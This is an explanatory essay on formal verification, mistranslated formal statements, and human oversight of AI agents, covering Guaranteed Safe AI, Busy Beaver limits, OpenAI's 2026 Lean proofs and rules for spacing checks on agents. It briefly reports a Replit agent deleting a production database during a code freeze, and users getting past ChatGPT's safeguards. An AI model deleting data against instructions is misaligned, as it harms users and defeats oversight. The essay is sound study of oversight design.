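An output may be harmful only because of what happens after somebody acts on it. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, therefore propose verifying an AI system together with an explicit description of its surroundings. This description, called a world model, expresses mathematically how the system affects the world, including what is uncertain. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier then provides a guarantee, which others can check, that the system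 meets the specification if the world behaves as the model describes.

For a system that balances a power grid, the world model might cover the generators, the lines, the weather and the demand for electricity. The specification might limit the probability of a blackout to one in ten thousand a year. The verifier would have to prove that the system stays within this limit in every situation the model allows. If no such proof is available, an estimated upper bound on the risk also meets the definition, provided the estimate becomes more accurate with more computation.

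Dalrymple and colleagues think that testing alone cannot provide enough confidence. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months before releasing it, but users found ways around its safeguards within a day. A self-driving car that covers a million miles without a test driver stepping in probably has a low failure rate, but only while conditions stay similar. If other drivers learn to drive more aggressively around such cars, that rate may no longer apply.

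Undecidability is not a serious obstacle to this approach because the verifier does not have to decide every case. Developers have to produce a system that has a guarantee, and they deploy only such a system. As with the Gödel machine, they may therefore have to discard a good system that lacks a guarantee.

The main criticism is that a proof about a model guarantees nothing about the world unless the model is accurate. The definition requires the world model to cover every future effect that matters to the specification. For a system that gives medical advice or negotiates with people, this would take a mathematical account of human bodies or behaviour far beyond present science. Andrew Dickson made this objection in a 2024 essay, *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*. Dalrymple and colleagues accept that "harm" and "causation" are hard to define formally, and suggest combining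 several specifications or learning a range of them. The criticism is strong for general-purpose assistants but much weaker for cryptographic programs, because engineers can describe almost everything that affects whether they work correctly.

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government research funder, has committed £59 million to the approach, according to its *Safeguarded AI* page. The programme began in 2024 under David Dalrymple. He wanted to show that AI could work in safety-critical industries under mathematical guarantees, and so build agreement that powerful AI should be deployed only through a "gatekeeper" that verifies it. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), he wrote that he had cancelled the part of the programme that would have developed specialised machine-learning systems, because general models were improving faster than he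 had expected and he thought they would soon have many of the necessary abilities.

His successor, Nora Ammann, set out the new plan in May 2026. She wrote in *Safeguarded AI* that the £18 million saved went to software tools that help large numbers of AI agents write formal models and proofs. She judged that international agreement on gatekeepers was now less likely in time, and made cybersecurity the first application. ARIA also dropped a planned round of projects on systems that control physical equipment. It said the pace of progress had disproved its hypothesis that high-risk AI might not become openly available. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

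ARIA's programme now aims mainly to use AI to verify other software and less to verify AI itself. It builds on work such as seL4, a verified operating-system kernel that withstood prolonged attacks by expert testers on real systems, including a manned helicopter. Ammann acknowledges that the effort needed to prove software correct has risen steeply with the size of the software, but she is betting that AI agents can change this. As the agents take over the proofs, people will have to concentrate on auditing the specifications and assumptions. ARIA made this change because of the speed of AI development and the politics of deployment, not because of any undecidability theorem.

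### The Busy Beaver problem

Software designers can avoid programs that they cannot verify. Researchers working on the Busy Beaver problem, which the mathematician Tibor Radó posed in 1962, cannot do this because the problem concerns every program of a given size. BB(n) is the largest number of steps that a Turing machine with n states and two symbols can take before halting when it starts on a blank tape, excluding the machines that run forever.

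Anyone who knew BB(n) could decide whether any n-state machine halts on a blank tape by running it for BB(n) steps, because a machine still running after that would never halt. No program can therefore compute BB(n) for every n, and a sound formal system can prove the correct value for only finitely many n. BB(n) can thus be used to find out how large programs have to be before standard mathematics can no longer settle their behaviour.

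Among Turing machines with one to four states, the longest runs that eventually halt last 1, 6, 21 and 107 steps. A five-state machine has a table of ten instructions. Each instruction either halts the machine or specifies one of two symbols to write, one of two directions to move and one of five states to enter next. That makes 21 possibilities for each instruction and about 17 trillion machines in all. In 1989 Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock found one that halts after 47,176,870 steps. In 2016 Alfonseca and colleagues reported that about 40 five-state machines seemed to run forever, but nobody had yet proved it. They used these small machines to suggest how hard it would be to analyse a superintelligent one.

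In 2024 an online collaboration called the Busy Beaver Challenge proved that BB(5) is 47,176,870, and the proof assistant Coq checked the proof. The collaboration's members wrote programs called deciders, each of which could recognise a particular pattern of endless behaviour and gave no answer for machines that did not show it. The general deciders all failed on a few machines, which needed proofs of their own. The collaboration therefore settled every five-state machine even though no single method works for machines of all sizes.

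The six-state case is much harder. One six-state machine, Antihydra, in effect starts with the number 8 and repeatedly multiplies by 3/2, rounding down. It halts if the odd numbers ever outnumber the even ones by more than two to one. If odd and even numbers turn up about equally often, as they seem to, the machine will almost certainly never halt. But nobody knows how to prove that it won't, and the problem resembles other unsolved problems about simple arithmetical sequences. There is no evidence that the question is independent of the usual axioms, so mathematicians may simply not have found the right idea yet.

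Known examples of independence involve larger machines. A machine can list the theorems of ZFC, the usual axioms of set theory, and halt if it finds a contradiction. If ZFC is consistent, the machine never halts, but by the second incompleteness theorem ZFC cannot prove this. If the machine has n states, ZFC also cannot prove the true value of BB(n). Otherwise, ZFC could prove that the machine never halts by proving that it is still running after BB(n) steps.

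In 2016, Adam Yedidia and Scott Aaronson published the first explicit machine whose behaviour ZFC cannot settle, which had 7,910 states. Stefan O'Rear reduced the number to 748, Johannes Riebel reached 745 in 2023, and by 2025 others had reduced it to 643. There is no reason to think this is the minimum, and Aaronson has conjectured that ZFC fails to determine BB(20). ZFC is known to settle every machine with up to five states and to fail for at least one with 643.

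A 643-state machine is tiny compared with ordinary commercial software, so even a small program can be subject to incompleteness. Ordinary software, such as a payroll system, is easier to analyse because programmers write it to perform tasks they understand, and its correctness does not normally depend on whether set theory is consistent.

### Gödel's letter and the cost of finding proofs

A proof may exist and still be too hard to find. Gödel raised this problem in a letter to John von Neumann on 20 March 1956. Given a formula F of first-order logic and a number n, it is decidable whether F has a proof of at most n symbols, because there are only finitely many texts to check. He asked how slowly φ(n), the number of steps a machine needs for the hardest formula, could grow using the best possible method.

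Checking every text of length 100 is hopeless, because 20 symbols give 20¹⁰⁰ such texts, or about 10¹³⁰. But Gödel saw no reason to rule out a method whose number of steps, φ(n), grew only in proportion to n or n². For n = 100, n² is only 10,000. A mathematician could then choose n so large that, if the machine found no proof, it would be pointless to think about the problem further. Gödel wrote that machines could then entirely replace mathematicians' thinking about yes-or-no questions, despite the undecidability of the *Entscheidungsproblem*. No reply from von Neumann is known. He was seriously ill and died the following February.

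Gödel's question is essentially what computer scientists now call the P versus NP problem. The problem is whether every problem whose solutions can be checked quickly can also be solved quickly. "Quickly" means that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Most experts expect the answer to be no, but nobody has proved it. Even a positive answer might be of no practical use, since a method that took n¹⁰⁰ steps on a problem of size n would be far too slow.

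Decidable problems can also take too long to solve in practice. Michael Fischer and Michael Rabin showed in 1974 that every decision procedure for Presburger's arithmetic of addition needs, for some statements of length n, at least 2 raised to the power 2ᶜⁿ steps, where c is a fixed positive number. These are worst cases, and useful statements are often much easier. People and heuristic programs already find proofs that mathematicians care about, and a negative answer to Gödel's question would not prevent them from doing so.

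Provers therefore usually fail because the search takes too long rather than because of incompleteness. A typical theorem has a proof from the usual axioms, but the prover must find it among an enormous number of dead ends. When a prover runs for a week without finding a proof, its user normally cannot tell whether the statement is false, independent of the axioms, or provable with a little more time. Independence is seldom the most likely explanation.

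Incompleteness is also connected to the length of proofs. Gödel announced in 1936 that a stronger system can drastically shorten the proofs of some statements that a weaker system already proves. For any computable function f, however fast it grows, some of these statements have a proof of length n in the stronger system, while their shortest proof in the weaker system is longer than f(n). A prover may therefore need a new axiom even for a theorem that its present axioms imply, because the proof from those axioms is too long to write down.

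In his letter, Gödel excluded only the choice of axioms from the work that machines could take over. A fast method for finding proofs would show what follows from a given set of axioms, but not whether to accept them. Gödel had suggested in 1947 that mathematicians might accept a new axiom of set theory because of its fruitful consequences, much as physicists accept a theory. A fast prover could help by deriving these consequences and searching for contradictions, but mathematicians would still have to decide which consequences counted in the axiom's favour.

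## Whether a formal statement says what was meant

Mathematicians could use a fast prover to find out what follows from their axioms, but only for statements written in the prover's own language. A person or program must first translate the question from ordinary language, a step called formalisation. The kernel checks the proof against the translated statement, not the original question, so it cannot detect a mistake in the translation.

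### How a faulty definition makes a hard theorem easy

Suppose somebody wants a formal proof of Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. The formal text needs a definition of "prime". A number above 1 is prime if every divisor is either 1 or the number itself, but the translator mistakenly writes "some divisor" instead of "every divisor".

1. The number 1 divides every number, so every number has a divisor that is either 1 or the number itself.
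2. By the faulty definition, every number above 1 is therefore prime.
3. Any even number n above 2 is the sum of 2 and n − 2, and both of these are above 1.
4. So every even number above 2 is the sum of two "primes".

The kernel correctly accepts this proof. Anyone who reads only the final theorem will think it states Goldbach's conjecture correctly, because the error is in a definition that may be hundreds of lines away. Testing the definition on 4 would expose the error, since a prover can show that 4 is prime under the faulty definition but can easily show that it is not under the correct one.

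A software convention can also make a translation go wrong. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) describes an author who defines n as the least natural number for which x + y = n has no solution in natural numbers. No such number exists, since x = n and y = 0 is always a solution. But Lean's function for the least member of a set of natural numbers returns 0 when the set is empty. Lean therefore takes n to be 0 and accepts any theorem about n that is true of 0, whereas a mathematician would have asked whether n exists.

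### An easier problem than the one intended

In November 2025 Aristotle, an AI prover built by the company Harmonic, found a Lean proof of a statement listed as problem 124 in a catalogue of the questions left by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The problem starts from a few whole numbers, each at least 3. If we subtract 1 from each and add up the reciprocals, the total must be at least 1. The numbers 3, 4 and 7 meet this condition, since 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/6 = 1. For them, the question is whether every sufficiently large whole number is a sum of distinct powers of 3, distinct powers of 4 and distinct powers of 7.

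In the version that Aristotle proved, 1 counts as a power of each number, which makes the problem easy. Suppose all the powers are listed in order of size, and x is any power on the list. The powers of 3 below x add up to at least (x − 1)/2, those of 4 to at least (x − 1)/3, and those of 7 to at least (x − 1)/6. Together they add up to at least x − 1, so the list leaves no gap that the earlier terms cannot fill. By a criterion that J. L. Brown published in 1961, every natural number is then a sum of the required kind. The harder version excludes 1 and requires the starting numbers to have no common factor. The argument then fails because no sum of the remaining powers makes 1 or 2.

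Terence Tao pointed out that Erdős posed the problem in three papers but left out a necessary condition in two of them. A faithful translation of those two papers gives the easy problem. Holub (2020), in *Understanding, Expression and Unwelcome Logic*, argues that what a person intends always contains more than any formulation of it. He thinks Lucas and Penrose were trying to defend this point and went wrong by presenting it as a consequence of Gödel's theorem. Erdős's papers are a good example of this gap, but it lies between a person's intention and his own words, so it does not imply that a machine would be worse than a colleague at working out what he meant. The main evidence for the harder reading was the third paper, which a program could also have read.

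Collections of formal problems contain many translation errors. The best-known collection is miniF2F, a set of 488 problems, mostly from school competitions, on which developers test their provers. Azim Ospanov, Farzan Farnia and Roozbeh Yousefzadeh audited it in *miniF2F-Lean Revisited* (2025) and found that the formal and informal statements differed in more than half the problems. Reservoir, an index of Lean software, lists another version of the set with its own corrections to both the formal and informal statements.

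These errors matter more when a prover works through a long list of open questions, because mistranslated questions are often easier to settle. One public collection contains 1,029 open conjectures in Lean. If translation errors had made 1 per cent of them trivial, a prover would probably settle those (about ten) long before it settled a correctly translated one. Its first reported successes would then be misleading, even though every proof was valid.

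### The proofs OpenAI published in 2026

OpenAI released several batches of AI-written mathematics in 2026, with varying amounts of formal checking. The February batch contained informal attempts at ten research problems from the First Proof challenge. In *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), OpenAI warned that correctness in such problems is "hard to establish without expert review". According to Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim*, after experts had commented, the company thought at least five of the proofs were likely to be correct, but it had to give up one it had been confident in.

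In August OpenAI published ten more results, each with a Lean proof. The company said in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* that the arguments were the model's, but that its staff had helped to formalise them and took responsibility for their correctness. *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026), a blog post by the technology company noze, lists three things that readers of such a proof still need to check: that nobody added axioms, that nobody used a shortcut around the kernel, and that the formal statement is the conjecture named in the announcement. Software can report extra axioms and most shortcuts, but the third check requires a comparison with something outside the formal text. A valid proof may also be less original than it looks. Scientific American reported that the key step in one of OpenAI's results combined ideas from papers of 2016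 and 2019, which the company's first press release did not appear to acknowledge.

In October, OpenAI released a far larger batch with the announcement *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. It contained 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. The model had attempted about 4,000 problems, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*.

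Reports differ on how many results had formal proofs, partly because they count different things. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026) counted 127 of the 372 problems. Qubit's *„A matematika történetének legjelentősebb pillanata* (2026) reported that the Lean files covered the main results of 162 of the 722 manuscripts. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reported that the figure in the repository was about 42 per cent of the main results by 29 November. OpenAI described the manuscripts as raw research data and warned that results without formal proofs might contain errors.

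OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day. Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* reports that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two borrowed from it. All three came from a group without Lean proofs, according to *New Math from OpenAI* (thezvi, 2026). A kernel would have caught this error, because a wrong sign breaks a step of the proof. OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts. Some revisions repaired proofs, but others corrected the statements or clarified the hypotheses, and a kernel cannot detect that a provable statement is not the one the author meant.

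Mathematicians have checked only part of the collection. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 manuscripts in and around his own field of number theory. He thought seven were relevant, and only one had a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to be correct or repairable, but he also expects some of the proofs to contain errors that may be serious. He is mainly worried about the results without formal proofs, which are more than half. Infobae also reports that some further papers were corrected because of errors that invalidated their conclusions. These reports don't give the total number of results confirmed by independent mathematicians, so the company's count of solved problems can only be read as the number it claims to have solved.

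### A correct theorem beside a different proof

The formal proof of OpenAI's most famous result does not match the paper it accompanies. On 8 September 2026 the company announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations for fluid motion always have well-behaved solutions. Its model found the argument in about 88 hours and formalised and verified it in another 17, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*.

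Bastounis and colleagues compared two parts of the paper with the Lean files. According to one lemma in the paper, bounds on the first m + 4 derivatives of a certain function are enough to control the first m derivatives of another. The closest Lean theorem requires bounds on the first m + 5, so it proves less. Elsewhere, the paper and the Lean files use different arguments to reach different bounds on an effect of the fluid's pressure. Bastounis and colleagues do not say that the paper is wrong, only that the Lean proof is no evidence that it is right.

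Lean can accept the translation of a proof even when the original proof is wrong. In one school-level example, ChatGPT, running OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra model, was asked to translate a faulty proof into Lean. The theorem, that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1, was true, but the faulty proof factorised the polynomial as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which is negative at x = 0. The model's Lean proof used the correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and was valid. An AI system that revises its translation until Lean accepts it will tend to repair or replace a bad argument, because Lean rejects a faithful translation of one.

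How much this matters depends on what the reader wants from the proof. Anders Hansen, one of the three, believes the Lean code does contain a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026). OpenAI replied that its models may have found two distinct proofs. Someone who only wants to know whether the theorem is true can rely on the Lean version if its final statement and definitions are right. A mathematician who wants to use the paper's stronger lemma in other work has to check it independently, because the Lean kernel has not checked that lemma.

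The two comparisons also take very different amounts of work. Bastounis and colleagues mention that a recent formalisation of Fermat's Last Theorem by Anthropic runs to 13 million lines. To check whether it proves the right theorem, a reader needs to examine the final statement and the definitions it depends on, which are usually a small part of the text. Checking that every lemma matches a paper would mean reading almost all of the formalisation.

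### Programs that meet the wrong requirement

Programmers have the same problem with specifications. Suppose engineers prove that a medicine pump never gives more than 10 milligrams in one dose. The proof is correct and covers every possible input. But the requirement sets no minimum time between doses, so the pump could still kill the patient by giving 10 milligrams every minute. A better prover wouldn't fix this, because it would be proving the same inadequate requirement. Approaches such as Guaranteed Safe AI therefore rely on somebody getting the specification right.

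In *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, Ghanem (2026) considers software projects in which AI models write the code, defend it and test it for weaknesses. He argues that other machines can do much of the independent checking that people used to do. A program that detects memory errors, for example, does not share a language model's tendencies. However, every such tool checks the code against a stated property, so it cannot reveal that the property itself permits the harm or omits a case. Ghanem concludes that only the owner of the requirement, the person or organisation the system is for, can settle whether it is right. He claims only that owners are entitled to decide what the system ought to do, not that they are infallible.

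This is a good argument about who should decide, but it does not show that only people can find the error. A language model trained on some medical text could flag ten doses in ten minutes as a possible error in the pump's specification. It would do this by comparing the requirement with general knowledge rather than the code with the requirement. The hospital would still have to choose a limit, perhaps after a doctor explained that some patients need two doses close together.

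Ghanem's claim about ownership also needs some qualification. The hospital may own the requirement, but it isn't entitled to accept whatever risk to patients it likes, and a regulator may overrule it. In mathematics there is often no owner. Erdős died in 1996, so nobody could ask him which version of problem 124 he wanted. Mathematicians had to judge which question was worth asking, and they could reasonably have kept both.

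### Whether a machine can check the translation

Bastounis and colleagues argue mathematically that no AI system can translate all mathematical text faithfully. Their example is a textbook that lists infinitely many polynomials. For each one, the author defines n as the least natural number for which an equation built from the polynomial has no solution in natural numbers, and then states a simple identity about n. The passage makes sense only if n exists. For a suitable list, no program can decide for every polynomial whether n exists, even with an oracle for the halting problem. Therefore, no program can translate every passage that makes sense and refuse every one that doesn't.

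The theorem does not show that people have an advantage over machines, since people also have no method for deciding in every such case whether n exists. A translator, human or machine, can avoid the decision by writing "if there is such an n, then the identity holds" and telling the author about the added condition. This version is weaker than the author's outright assertion, as Bastounis and colleagues might object, but the reader can see the change, whereas Lean returns 0 without warning. Like other undecidability results, the theorem does not establish how often a good translator errs on ordinary texts.

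The available measurements suggest that errors are common. Ospanov, Farnia and Yousefzadeh tested systems on the miniF2F problem set. Each system had to read a problem in English, translate it into Lean and prove it, and it scored only if the formal statement matched the English one. Earlier work had reported accuracies of 97 per cent for translation and 69 per cent for proof. If these figures had been reliable and independent, the combined process should have succeeded about 67 per cent of the time. The best combination of translator and prover managed about 36 per cent. Much of the shortfall came from mismatches between the English and formal statements in miniF2F itself, and the best score rose to 70 per cent after they corrected the set. The test used school-level problems and 2025 models, so the scores are weak evidence about current systems. But they show that a high reported accuracy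 for translation can hide many failures when the problem set used to measure it is faulty.

Textbooks are harder to translate because each definition depends on earlier ones. In spring 2026 Meta announced that AI had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into about 500,000 lines of Lean. Other AI systems did most of the checking for faithfulness. Bastounis and colleagues quote several Lean users who examined the results. Meta claimed to have formalised 56 per cent of the target statements in one book, but Jack McCarthy could not find one of these without a fatal error. Brian Nugent found that the results proved in the algebraic geometry book were exactly those that Lean's main library already contained. These comments are about individual books and do not survey all 26. But if McCarthy is right, the AI checkers approved a book in which they should have rejected every statement.

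A model did much better on the Navier–Stokes proof. When Bastounis and colleagues asked GPT-6 Astra about the lemma on derivatives, it found the extra derivative in the Lean version, and the lines responsible for it, in less than four minutes. It explained the difference between the two pressure bounds just as quickly. People then confirmed both findings by careful reading, which they describe as highly time-consuming. However, Bastounis and colleagues had named the passages in their questions and told the model that they suspected a mistranslation. We therefore can't tell from this exchange whether the model would have found the problem in a hundred pages without a hint, or how often it would report a mismatch in a faithful translation. A useful trial would mix good and bad translations and count both missed mistranslations and false alarms.

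### What a second machine's agreement is worth

Developers often have one model translate a statement and another confirm the translation. The value of the confirmation depends on whether the two models tend to fail on the same statements. Ghanem expresses this with a formula that he applies to the writing and testing of code, and it works equally well for translation. Let b be the chance that the translator misreads a particular statement, and let t be the chance that the checker overlooks the misreading. Averaged over all statements, the chance that an error survives is

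P = E[b] E[t] + Cov(b, t).

The first term is the product of the averages of b and t. The second, the covariance, is positive when statements that mislead the translator also tend to mislead the checker.

Suppose that 200 out of 1,000 statements are ambiguous. The translator misreads half of these and makes no other mistakes, so its average error rate is 10 per cent. The checker would miss half of the errors in ambiguous statements and catch any error elsewhere, so its chance of missing an error, averaged over all the statements, is also 10 per cent. The translator makes 100 errors, all in ambiguous statements, and the checker misses 50 of them. Multiplying the two averages would give an estimate of only 10 missed errors.

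Ghanem reports a study in which coding agents using 23 models produced 48 programs from the same specification. The programs often failed together, especially where the specification was difficult or ambiguous. A majority vote among three programs reduced the average number of failures from about 387 to 131. In another study, a vote among five programs achieved less than half of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed. So a second or third machine helps, but multiplying the machines' error rates as if they were independent would understate the risk of a shared error. Ghanem proposes measuring this dependence by planting known errors and comparing how often the checker misses them with how often it misses the first machine's own errors.

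A stricter test for translations of an open problem is to have two systems each write a formal statement without seeing the other's, and then have a prover try to show that the statements are equivalent. If it proves that they are not equivalent, at least one translation is wrong, and this conclusion doesn't depend on trusting either model. If it proves that they are equivalent, any misreading is one that both systems share. Two systems that read only the papers in which Erdős left out the condition would probably agree on the easy version of problem 124. The test also no longer helps once a system has proved both statements, because any two theorems are logically equivalent. Comparing the definitions is then better, for example by checking whether both count 4 as prime.

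Human agreement has similar weaknesses. People may share a misreading, and Ghanem points out that a reviewer who sees the machine's verdict before forming an opinion is no longer independent of it. Tao reported that nobody had noticed how easy the published version of problem 124 was until Aristotle proved it. An unexpectedly short proof can be a sign of a mistranslation, so a prover may be one of the best tools for finding statements that differ from what their authors meant.

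## Ways of dividing the work between people and machines

A person who checks a machine's work can affect the result only if the machine requests input that matters and uses it. One design might require a person's signature under a finished report, while another might require the person's input at every doubtful step. Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, compare such designs by treating each as an oracle machine, Turing's model of a program that can query an outside source. In these designs, the person answers the queries of a program written by the designers.

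Chiodo and colleagues treat a person's answers as inputs that the designers cannot predict. Unlike a mathematical oracle, the person is not assumed to be always right. Someone may answer the same question differently when tired, and a question about whether a risk is worth taking may have no correct answer. The model describes how an arrangement uses human answers, good or bad, so it does not imply that people can solve undecidable problems.

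### What the machine asks

Chiodo and colleagues distinguish three ways of dividing the work between people and machines, using the idea of a "real query". A question is a real query if its answer changes which outputs the computation can produce. Being able to stop the machine does not count as a real query.

- In trivial monitoring, the machine asks no real queries. The person can only let it continue or stop it.
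- In endpoint action, the machine asks exactly one real query and then halts, with the answer as its output. Logicians call this a many-one reduction.
- In involved interaction, the machine asks more than one real query, possibly with no limit fixed in advance, and computes between the answers. This is a Turing reduction.

Their example is a program that plans car journeys. Under trivial monitoring, the driver enters a destination and accepts or rejects the one route the program displays. Under endpoint action, the driver chooses among several routes, perhaps the fastest and the most economical. In an involved interaction, the driver might type "I want to visit my sibling". The program asks when the driver wants to travel, what they need to carry and who else is coming, and each answer affects what it asks next. It may then recommend taking a train, or travelling on a day closer to the sibling's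 birthday.

A program can ask many questions without the interaction being complex. Instead of asking 20 fixed yes-or-no questions, for example, it could in principle offer one choice among 2²⁰ (about a million) routes. The two designs are almost equivalent mathematically, although only the questions are usable. Whether a question counts as a real query depends on the whole computation. Suppose a program is trying to find a whole number n, the sum of two unknown whole numbers m and k. Asking whether m is even is not a real query, because every value of n remains possible. Asking afterwards whether k is even does count, because the two answers together determine whether n is even.

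Chiodo and colleagues recommend involved interaction where possible. With the same person as the oracle, a machine that can make repeated queries can solve more problems than one that can make only one, and each query gives an observer some idea of what the machine is doing. This is a sound argument about what the pair could achieve with good answers, but a person with an independent 95 per cent chance of answering each of 20 questions correctly has only about a 36 per cent chance of answering them all correctly. The definition of involved interaction also allows useless questions. A machine could ask for the sum of 1 and 1 and make its output depend on the answer, or do the opposite of whatever the person advised. Counting real queries can therefore show when the person has no influence, but it cannot show that the person's influence is useful.

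### Five classes of failure

One member of the group advised more than 25 AI start-ups on ethics between 2020 and 2022. Their developers understood technical faults well but tended to dismiss everything else as human error. Chiodo and colleagues therefore divided failures into five classes:

1. the machine's components, for example when it meets an input that nobody expected;
2. the process, for example when the person has too little time to react;
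3. the interface, for example when a warning is incomprehensible;
4. the person, through fatigue, say, or automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output;
5. outside circumstances, such as unreasonable laws or pressure from an employer.

The main example is the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in March 2018. The car had been driving itself for 19 minutes, with an employee at the wheel to take over if needed. It detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before the collision, but its designers had not provided for people crossing outside a marked crossing, and it spent the next 4.1 seconds classifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or something else. It warned the employee 0.2 seconds before impact, about the time a person takes to react. The employee had been looking down for six seconds, allegedly at a phone. Investigators also criticised Uber's safety culture, but legal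 liability fell on the employee.

Chiodo and colleagues class this as trivial monitoring, although the employee could steer as well as brake. The label is reasonable because taking the wheel ended the car's computation rather than giving it input. An endpoint action can fail just as badly. When Notre-Dame caught fire in 2019, the detection system sent the monitoring office the word "fire" without the exact location, so a guard climbed to the wrong attic. More than 30 minutes passed before anyone called the fire brigade.

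### Explanation and responsibility

After an accident, an investigator wants to know how the system reached its decision and who was responsible for it. Chiodo and colleagues argue that no arrangement serves both purposes well. Involved interaction leaves a record of questions and answers that helps to explain the decision, but the person and the machine have influenced each other so often that it is hard to tell whose contribution caused the harm. If a person makes one choice at the end, that choice is easy to identify, but the machine's reasoning before it may be completely obscure.

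They call this trade-off unavoidable, but their argument supports only a weaker claim. If the machine's part is deterministic and somebody has kept the record, an investigator can rerun the program with one answer changed and see whether the harm still occurs. But a different answer may trigger new questions, and nobody knows how the person would have answered those, so rerunning the program can reduce the difficulty without always removing it.

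For cases that remain unclear, Chiodo and colleagues point to British decisions about workers who developed mesothelioma, a cancer caused by asbestos, after exposure at several employers. No one could prove which employer had caused the disease, so the court divided liability according to the exposure at each. Chiodo and colleagues suggest that a court could avoid making the operator a scapegoat by similarly dividing liability between the operator and the developer. However, measuring each party's share of a decision would be harder than measuring exposure to asbestos.

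### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

*Article 14* of the European Union's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* summary, overseers must be able to monitor, interpret and override the system, and must know that they may come to rely on it too much. For remote biometric identification, at least two competent people must verify critical decisions, with some exceptions for law enforcement and border control.

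The duty does not apply yet, because an amending regulation that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed it. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) gives the new dates for the requirements: 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment, credit assessment, education and law enforcement, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices, toys and lifts. A system already on the market by the relevant date generally comes under the Act only if its design changes significantly afterwards, so some systems may stay outside Article 14 for years.

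Chiodo and colleagues criticise European law for concentrating on what the person does at the end of the process. The word "effectively" in Article 14 suggests that trivial monitoring is not enough, but the law does not specify which arrangement would be. Overseers are also supposed to protect people's health, safety and fundamental rights, but someone who sees only a finished score, and not how the system reached it, may be unable to tell whether it violates anyone's rights. Chiodo and colleagues want the law to require the machine to take the person's input on at least some matters that affect the result.

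They support this with a case about SCHUFA, a German company that calculates credit scores. Formally, a lender could make its own decision after receiving a score, which would be an endpoint action. But in December 2023 the Court of Justice of the European Union treated the scoring itself as an automated decision under data protection law where lenders relied heavily on it. The case supports the claim that an arrangement can become trivial monitoring without any change to its design. It also shows that judges can recognise this by looking at what people do, which may be a better test than counting the questions in the software, because a company could add questions that nobody needs to think about.

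### How far apart the checks may be

An AI agent may work for hours, and its users cannot approve every action. Li and colleagues showed that some errors cannot be detected from a system's own record. They also proposed a rule for how long a system may run before a person or machine checks it against outside information.

They divide the work into units. For a coding agent, a unit might be one cycle of editing, testing and trying again. Let p be a lower bound on the chance that a unit is right, given that all the earlier units since the last check were right. The chance that L units in a row are right is then at least pᴸ. Let τ be the lowest acceptable value of this chance for a whole segment, meaning the units between two checks. The longest segment that meets the target has

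L* = ⌊ln τ / ln p⌋

units, where the brackets mean rounding down to a whole number. If p = 0.95 and τ = 0.5, then ln τ / ln p is about 13.5, so L* = 13. The guarantee after 13 units is 0.95¹³, or about 51 per cent, and a fourteenth unit would reduce it to 49 per cent. With p = 0.99, the same target permits 68 units, and with p = 0.999 it permits 692. Near p = 1, halving the error rate roughly doubles the permitted distance. A stricter target has the opposite effect: with p = 0.95 and τ = 0.9, the system needs a check after every second unit.

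The rule does not require errors to be independent, but its assumptions are still demanding. Each segment must start in a correct state. The bound p must hold for the thirteenth unit as well as the first, and the bound fails if a model gets worse as its record grows. Somebody must also measure p on the actual task, by a standard that includes any irreversible damage. An agent built by Replit deleted a customer's production database during a code freeze. Such a deletion could occur at the third unit of 13, so Li and colleagues recommend a separate check before every serious irreversible action.

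Li and colleagues suggest that measurements of how AI agents perform on tasks of different lengths can help to estimate p, once they are matched to the units of a particular task. METR, which makes such measurements, found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a 2025 model, succeeded half the time on tasks that take a person about 55 minutes, and 80 per cent of the time on tasks of about 20 minutes. If errors occurred at a constant rate, a 50 per cent chance of success at 55 minutes would imply an 80 per cent chance at about 18 minutes, close to the measured 20. This supports the rule only weakly, because METR's figures average over many different tasks and include runs in which the model recovered from its own mistakes.

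A target of 0.5 is less alarming than it sounds because it applies to the work before it is checked. Suppose a check never spoils correct work and repairs faulty work at least 99 per cent of the time. A task of 100 units then needs eight checks, at most 13 units apart, and the chance that any of them leaves an error is at most 3.8 per cent. With only one check, at the end, the bound is about 1 per cent. The larger figure counts intermediate errors that a later check might repair, so the comparison does not show that a single check is better. It also assumes that the final check is equally good at finding an error anywhere in the 100 units, but in practice an early mistake may have affected everything built on it. The formula limits the distance between checks once somebody has chosen a target, but it does not determine whether more frequent checks are worth the extra effort.

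### Five kinds of task

The right check also depends on the task. Li and colleagues grade tasks by how easy the output is to verify, how long the work takes and how irreversible it is, how much people disagree about the goal, and how much accountability the decision requires. They use these grades to describe five tiers.

| Tier | Examples | Where human judgement enters |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Mechanically verifiable | Proof checking, compilation of programs | Review of the specification and the verifier before the run |
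| 2. Statistically auditable | Recommendation, sorting of content | Choice of samples and correct labels for audits |
| 3. Long and open-ended | Autonomous agents, self-driving cars | Spaced checks, checks before irreversible actions, and exceptions; automatic safeguards where people are too slow |
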